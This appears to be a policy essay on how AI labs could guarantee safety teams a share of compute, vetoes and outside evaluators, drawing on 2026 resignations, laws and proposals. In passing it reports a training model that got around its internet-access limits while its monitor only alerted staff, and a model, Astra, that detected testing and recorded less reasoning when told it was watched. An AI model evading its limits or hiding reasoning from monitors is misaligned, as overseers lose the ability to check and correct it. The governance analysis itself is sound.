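In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of its 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days and most of the directors left. The letter was probably not the only cause, since investors also wanted Altman back, but few companies could have kept operating after losing nine-tenths of their staff.

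That is the clearest example of collective power at an AI lab, and the staff used it to restore a chief executive. The signatories' unity did not last. A year later OpenAI had about 1,700 employees, most of whom had not been there to sign. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a former researcher as saying that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August 2024.

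The letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, had more signatories and made a milder demand. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI development. They argued that society might need to buy time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Because leaders and staff signed the same text and nobody threatened to leave, the letter is hard to see as staff putting pressure on their employers.

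Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump refused. Six companies later promised the White House they would police themselves. No one can show that the letter caused any of this, because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week before it appeared.

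Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before his shares were due to vest. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic and had moved to safety research only a week earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

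Coxon's resignation may not have prompted Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, although the essay came out within days. The essay doesn't mention him. It gives two other reasons, the speed of AI progress since the middle of the year and the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Discussion of pacing at OpenAI had probably started before Coxon left, since Altman responded that it had been a primary topic there "in recent weeks", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

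Coxon's resignation may have affected public opinion more than company policy. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls it the tipping point that led others to say openly what they already thought. That is plausible, and the resignation may have made Amodei's essay easier to publish. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon acknowledged that leaving would not slow the race on its own.

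Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), which explained the decision after Coxon's resignation, argued that political support for restraint is unlikely while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing. No change at Anthropic can be traced to Benton's departure. METR's eleven-week assessment of the company came out in early November, so METR must have begun it before Benton left.

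David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn after more than three years. He had led the drafting of the current version of its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. His essay in The Atlantic criticised a culture of fixing problems only after they appear. One of his examples was a model in training that got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model off automatically, but it only alerted staff.

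Robinson wrote that he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were too absorbed in current projects to attempt much, according to Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. This is an argument for a larger staff, since a team with no spare time can't do much beyond the next launch. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. It had begun all three before Robinson left, so the reply isn't evidence that his departure changed anything.

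Each resignation also removes someone from the safety team who could have objected next time. Buck Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving companies that have very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. One departure removes a tenth of Team A's reviewers but only a hundredth of Team B's. The clearest 2026 case of staff concerns stopping a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, involved researchers who were still at OpenAI.

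### What a lab loses when people leave

Automation weakens researchers' threat to quit. Infobae reported that in March 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff that AI might soon do most technical tasks and that the company could slow its hiring to avoid layoffs later. The table shows how much of the invented lab's research output would be lost if researchers quit and were not replaced, while the agents kept working. The last column assumes that 91% leave, about the fraction of OpenAI's staff who signed the 2023 letter.

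| Level of agent use | Output lost if 100 of 1,000 quit | Output lost if 910 of 1,000 quit |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 10% | 91% |
| August 2026 | 2.4% | 22% |
| October 2026 | 1.5% | 14% |

If staff carried out a threat to leave that would have almost closed the lab before it had agents, the lab would now lose between a seventh and a quarter of its output. This assumes that the 90 people who stay can direct all the agents. If people must do a tenth of the work on every project, those 90 can support only 900 workdays of work a day, and at the August level the lab would lose 78% of its output.

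Staff therefore keep much of their bargaining power as long as the lab needs them for work that agents can't do. But if agents can do nearly everything, an employee adds little research, and the lab loses little when they leave. These are the conditions the five-step argument describes, so the objection that people have leverage is weakest there.

A safety team on its own has less leverage than these figures suggest, because executives who care little about safety research may not mind losing the team. Losing a pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably set a lab back more in the short run.

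Competition for recruits can also push labs toward responsible practices. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite the practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. This pressure depends on labs wanting to hire many people, because AI agents don't turn down job offers.

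### People who can tell outsiders

A larger human staff makes it more likely that outsiders will learn of a serious breach, and adding agents doesn't replace that safeguard. Outsiders learned about the Superalignment team's missing compute because people who knew about it told a reporter. Suppose everyone on a team knows about a breach, and each person independently has a 2% chance of making it public. The chance that at least one of them does is 18% for Team A's ten people and 87% for Team B's 100. In practice, people influence one another and a lab can keep a secret from most of its staff, so a large team is a weaker safeguard than in this example.

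A lab can also make its staff more cautious. Mint reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information around the time Robinson left, and thezvi identifies them as safety researchers. Whatever they did, their former colleagues are probably more careful now about talking to anyone outside the lab.

Agents leave detailed records, which are often better evidence than a person's memory. But the lab stores those records, writes the agents' instructions and decides what outsiders may see. The records can also become less informative when a model knows it is being monitored. Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

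Embedded evaluators could replace some of what staff provide here. Amodei proposed giving them desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees, and letting them publish without Anthropic's editorial control. According to Infobae, the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Evaluators should find it easier than employees to report bad news, because their pay and careers don't depend on the lab in the same way.

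Evaluators still need people to talk to. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on staff interviews, and even an outside evaluator with access to the lab needs someone to tell them which projects to look at. If a lab had only a few employees, all close to its leaders, evaluators would have to rely mostly on documents and logs that the lab had chosen to keep.

Speaking up doesn't give anyone the power to decide. The researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. According to 80,000 Hours, they told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's published safety report on Astra was, in thezvi's reading, full of warnings. Its lead writer, Robinson, resigned soon after it was published.

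## Making a compute share or a veto last

A safety team can quickly lose its chips and its say over releases if the executives who granted them can take them back. Executives have the most reason to do so when the team wants to delay a valuable model, or when another team could use the chips to finish one before a rival does.

Take ten models from the invented lab, each with a serious fault. Delaying the first to fix it would cost the lab $10 million, the second $20 million, and so on up to $100 million for the tenth. Executives would give up as much as $20 million for safety without anyone forcing them, so they delay two models even if the safety team has no veto. If the team has a veto, and overriding it would cost the lab $30 million in lost staff, customers and reputation, executives put up with any delay that costs $50 million or less. Five models wait, so the veto has changed three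 decisions. A veto changes a decision only when

W < c ≤ W + K

Here c is the cost of the delay, W is what executives would give up even without the veto, and K is the cost of overriding the veto. The veto changes eight decisions if K is $80 million, but none if K is zero, however firmly the lab worded it.

A weak veto fails first when a delay would be most expensive. If more capable models are both more valuable and more dangerous, those are also the cases where the team is most needed.

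A team that expects to lose its chips after an unwelcome finding may choose research that is unlikely to produce one, even if executives never withdraw anything.

### Ways to bind a lab

The table compares several ways of raising K. Outside verification is in the last row because it makes a broken promise harder to hide but can't stop executives from breaking it.

| What holds the promise in place | Who could break or change it | What that would cost them |
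|---|---|---|
| Published commitment | Executives, by publishing a new version | Criticism, perhaps some resignations |
| Board rule | A majority of directors, or executives who keep the directors uninformed | A recorded vote, or their jobs if the directors find out |
| Contract with an outside body | The lab, by paying damages, or both sides by agreement | The damages and the legal fees |
| Company charter | Directors and shareholders voting for an amendment | Time, publicity and a possible lawsuit |
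| Law | The lab, by accepting the penalty, or a government that repeals the law or doesn't enforce it | Fines for the lab, political trouble for the government |
| Outside verification | The lab, by ending access or removing findings | Credibility |

A lab can easily change its published commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements, ASL-4, before it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, though its policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had promised in the first version, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic also said that its current policy does set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main list of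 changes on its website didn't mention that the promise had been dropped. That change appeared only in a marked-up PDF linked from the page.

A board rule takes the decision away from the chief executive, provided the directors learn of any breach and keep their seats. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost theirs.

A charter is harder to change because in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, an amendment generally needs approval from the board and then the shareholders. But shareholders can't be relied on to protect a clause that reserves compute for safety, since they might gain from removing it. The charter could instead let an independent body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, veto any cut to that compute.

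A contract can protect a safety team's compute only if somebody outside the lab can sue to enforce it. A lab could promise a nonprofit that its safety team will get a certain share of research compute, and agree to pay a penalty if it doesn't. But American courts usually refuse to enforce an agreed penalty far above the other side's likely loss, and a nonprofit loses little money when a lab breaks this promise. It might work better for the lab to pay a cloud company in advance for chips that only the safety team may use. Executives couldn't give those chips to another team, but they could still stop the safety team from running a model on them by refusing to let its weights leave the lab's own servers, whether for good security reasons or as an excuse.

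A law is the hardest of these for a lab to undo, but its force depends on the penalty. Team A's compute is worth $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If a law required the lab to provide that share but capped the fine at $1 million, the lab could take the chips back and recover the fine within a day.

### Rules in force and proposals

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks companies that sign it to give the people who manage risk resources appropriate to the level of risk. These include computing power, staff, money and access to information. The code doesn't set a percentage, so a lab could call either 0.3% or 10% of its research compute an appropriate amount for its safety team.

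Companies that don't sign the code can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is more than Team A's compute costs in a year. The fine is large enough to matter, but the duty is too vague for a safety team to rely on when it asks for chips.

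California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more specific about internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a framework covering how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the lab's oversight. They must also send the state summaries of these assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't give anyone the power to block internal use, and it doesn't address how much compute a safety team gets.

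SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A lab could therefore make a voluntary promise of a compute share legally binding by writing it into its framework. But the lab could revise the framework later, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Labs have good reason to keep promises of a compute share or a veto out of the document the law requires. A law that enforces whatever a lab chooses to promise may encourage labs to promise less. Zvi takes Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as a sign that labs will submit one document for the law and use another "for real".

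In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. A third of the invented lab's research compute is about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times Team A's share. But they asked for a share of budgets, so a company could meet the target largely with salaries, or with compute that its safety team doesn't direct. "Ethical use" is also broad enough to include a lot of ordinary product work.

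A law on compute shares would have to apply to companies, because a share of a budget isn't a property of any one model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a general case for regulating large AI developers as companies, as American law already does with banks and insurers. They argue that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, quickly go out of date. But rules for companies may not work as intended, since forcing American banks to create risk committees didn't measurably reduce their risk.

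In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a plan in which the government first specifies when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Labs that pass that threshold would then get incentives to shift resources away from the riskiest research and towards work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. A lab could meet the goal of spreading benefits by using more of its chips to serve customers, which would slow risky research without giving its safety team anything.

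Amodei's proposals of November 2026 concentrate on decisions. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, the second of five principles would let the government block a lab from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it, subject to a defined administrative process. Labs would have to assess the risks before training or internal use. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

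The plan also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and a legal wait would need the same exemption to give safety teams a head start. If the new model is 1.5 times as productive, as assumed earlier, Team A would gain 9,300 workdays from a 60-day wait with that exemption, and Team C would gain 930.

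None of the five principles reserves compute for a safety team. The government would hold the power to block a model, but a safety team could gain from it indirectly. If the law required the lab to include a serious finding in a risk assessment, officials could act on it even if executives had ignored it. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. A company that had dismissed its safety team's written warning would presumably find it harder to show reasonable care, so executives would have more to lose by ignoring one.

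The strength of a government veto depends on what officials have to prove to use it. thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress appeared to set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. If officials could block a model only in the most extreme cases, the veto would do little to help a safety team with good but incomplete evidence.

### What embedded evaluators can verify

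Most of these promises are worth little if outsiders can't tell when a lab breaks them. Taking back half of Team A's compute for three months would free up chips worth about $62 million. If exposure would cost the lab $100 million and the chance of being caught is only 10%, the expected cost is $10 million, so the lab gains by breaking the promise. If evaluators raise that chance to 90%, the expected cost rises to $90 million, which is more than the lab would gain.

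On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised Anthropic permanent outside evaluators, with immediate effect. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. In an essay quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei wrote that one of their tasks would be to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Altman quickly pledged to do the same at OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

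CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, in negotiating the details, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

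Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Faculty, and already runs a joint business group with Faculty's owner, the consulting company Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it model access and tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

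OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for short pilots with agreed scopes. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but says their access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. Apollo gets six people inside the company for four months, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce gets six weeks and can't publish its results on models that OpenAI keeps internal.

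None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If the company promised its safety team a share of compute, these evaluators would have no mandate to find out whether the team received it. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under a White House accord, which may be true. Three safety researchers it had recently dismissed see the pilots as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

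METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn about compute when a lab cooperates. According to the summary Zvi quotes, METR's staff saw figures for training compute in many areas, spending on running agents over time, and headcount. KSL reports that they also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration. An evaluator with similar data could probably work out a safety team's share of compute in a few days.

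Informing the public is harder. Anthropic arranged this assessment separately from its embedded evaluators and could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to state its overall conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on redacted evidence. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the report, includes METR's judgment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that the public therefore could neither weigh it nor reconcile it with other evidence.

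Sam McCandlish, who publicly defended the redactions, is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The same senior person therefore approves development decisions and argues for limits on what outsiders may read about them. He is a company insider, though his reasons may be sound.

Evaluators also need time and people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and contrasts them with the large teams of examiners who work inside big banks. If each of the six checked five agent-workdays a day, together they would cover about 1% of the invented lab's agent work at the August level. Checking a compute share takes much less work, because the software that assigns jobs to chips already records who used what.

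### A model compute commitment

A lab could make its promise easy to check by defining every term in advance. The table shows such a commitment for the invented lab, using Team A's 10%.

| Term | Possible wording | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 10% of all chip-hours used for research, including rented chips and final training runs | The share shrinks as the lab buys more chips |
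| Type | 10% of experiment compute and 10% of inference compute, separately, on chips of the same average quality | The team gets agents but can't train models, or gets only old chips |
| Choice of work | Only projects chosen by the head of the safety team count; required monitoring is extra | Executives count safeguards or product work towards the 10% |
| Queue priority | Safety jobs wait no longer, and lose chips no more often, than the median capabilities job | The team's jobs stop whenever the lab is busy |
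| Period | Two years, with the share measured every month | Executives postpone the compute until the last year |
| Who may change it | The board, with the consent of an independent trust | Executives cut the share to get a release out |
| Notice | 90 days before any cut; in a security emergency, the lab may borrow chips for 14 days and must return the same amount within 60 | The team loses half-finished experiments |
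| Publication | The monthly percentages, any borrowing and any change, every quarter | Nobody outside notices a breach |
| Audit | An embedded evaluator reads the job records and publishes whether the lab met each term | The lab's own figures are wrong or misleading |

Measuring the team's compute share monthly matters because an annual average can hide a gap when the team most needs compute. A team that gets 12% for ten months and nothing for the two months before a major release still averages 10% over the year, but it can't test the model that the lab is about to release.

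The first term would have settled most of the confusion over OpenAI's Superalignment pledge. The emergency clause covers times when a lab legitimately needs every chip, for instance to investigate a break-in. If the commitment didn't allow the lab to borrow chips, executives would probably break it in the first crisis and find it easier to break the next time.

The lab needs to publish only percentages. A rival that learns the safety team used 9.8% of research compute in March can't calculate how many chips the lab owns or what it trained on them. Anthropic's main argument for redaction, the risk of helping competitors, therefore has little force here. An evaluator could publish the audit as a yes or no on each term.

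A safety team's veto needs similar terms. The lab would have to define which decisions the veto covers, how long the team has to decide, who can override the team, and how soon the lab has to disclose an override. When the fault is dangerous to describe, the lab may need to limit disclosure to the board and an evaluator. Even then, an executive who overrides the team would have to give a reason to someone who doesn't work for the executive.

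### Objections to fixed shares

Both the 14-day rule and a required share of compute give other teams a reason to label their work as safety. Letting the head of the safety team choose the projects helps, but executives usually appoint that person and could choose someone who likes working on products. An evaluator who checks only the job records wouldn't notice. Evaluators would also have to read a sample of the projects, which takes judgement and invites argument. A larger required share makes relabelling more tempting, so a third of the budget would probably attract far more of it than a tenth.

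A fixed share can also waste compute. In the earlier example where people had to do a tenth of every project, 71% of Team A's agent time would have gone to waste. The lab could avoid this by letting the team lend chips to others and recall them at 30 days' notice. The team could also use loans to bargain, for example by lending chips in return for earlier access to a checkpoint. Executives might press a small team to lend most of its chips permanently, so the quarterly figures should include loans.

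Executives may also treat a guaranteed minimum as a maximum, so a team with a right to 10% of the lab's compute may find it harder to get 15% in a month when it needs that much.

Critics of AI regulation worry that it favours established companies. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November plan, arguing that rules aimed at labs that can afford large legal teams let those labs write the rules and shut others out.

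For a compute share, this objection applies mostly to the paperwork. Ten per cent costs the invented lab $500 million a year and a lab with a hundredth of its budget $5 million, so the burden is proportionate. But if an audit costs each lab $3 million, that is 0.06% of the large lab's research compute budget and 6% of the small one's. A size threshold would exempt small labs from this cost. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for a law would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

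A voluntary share has the opposite problem, because it handicaps the lab that adopts it. A lab that gives safety 10% of its research compute has about 9% less for everything else than an equally large rival that gives 1%. The difference is modest, but executives in a close race may think it matters. Labs could agree to adopt the same share, though it isn't clear that competition law would allow this. The Business Times raises this doubt about any joint slowdown, and it might also apply to an agreement among rivals on how to divide their research budgets.
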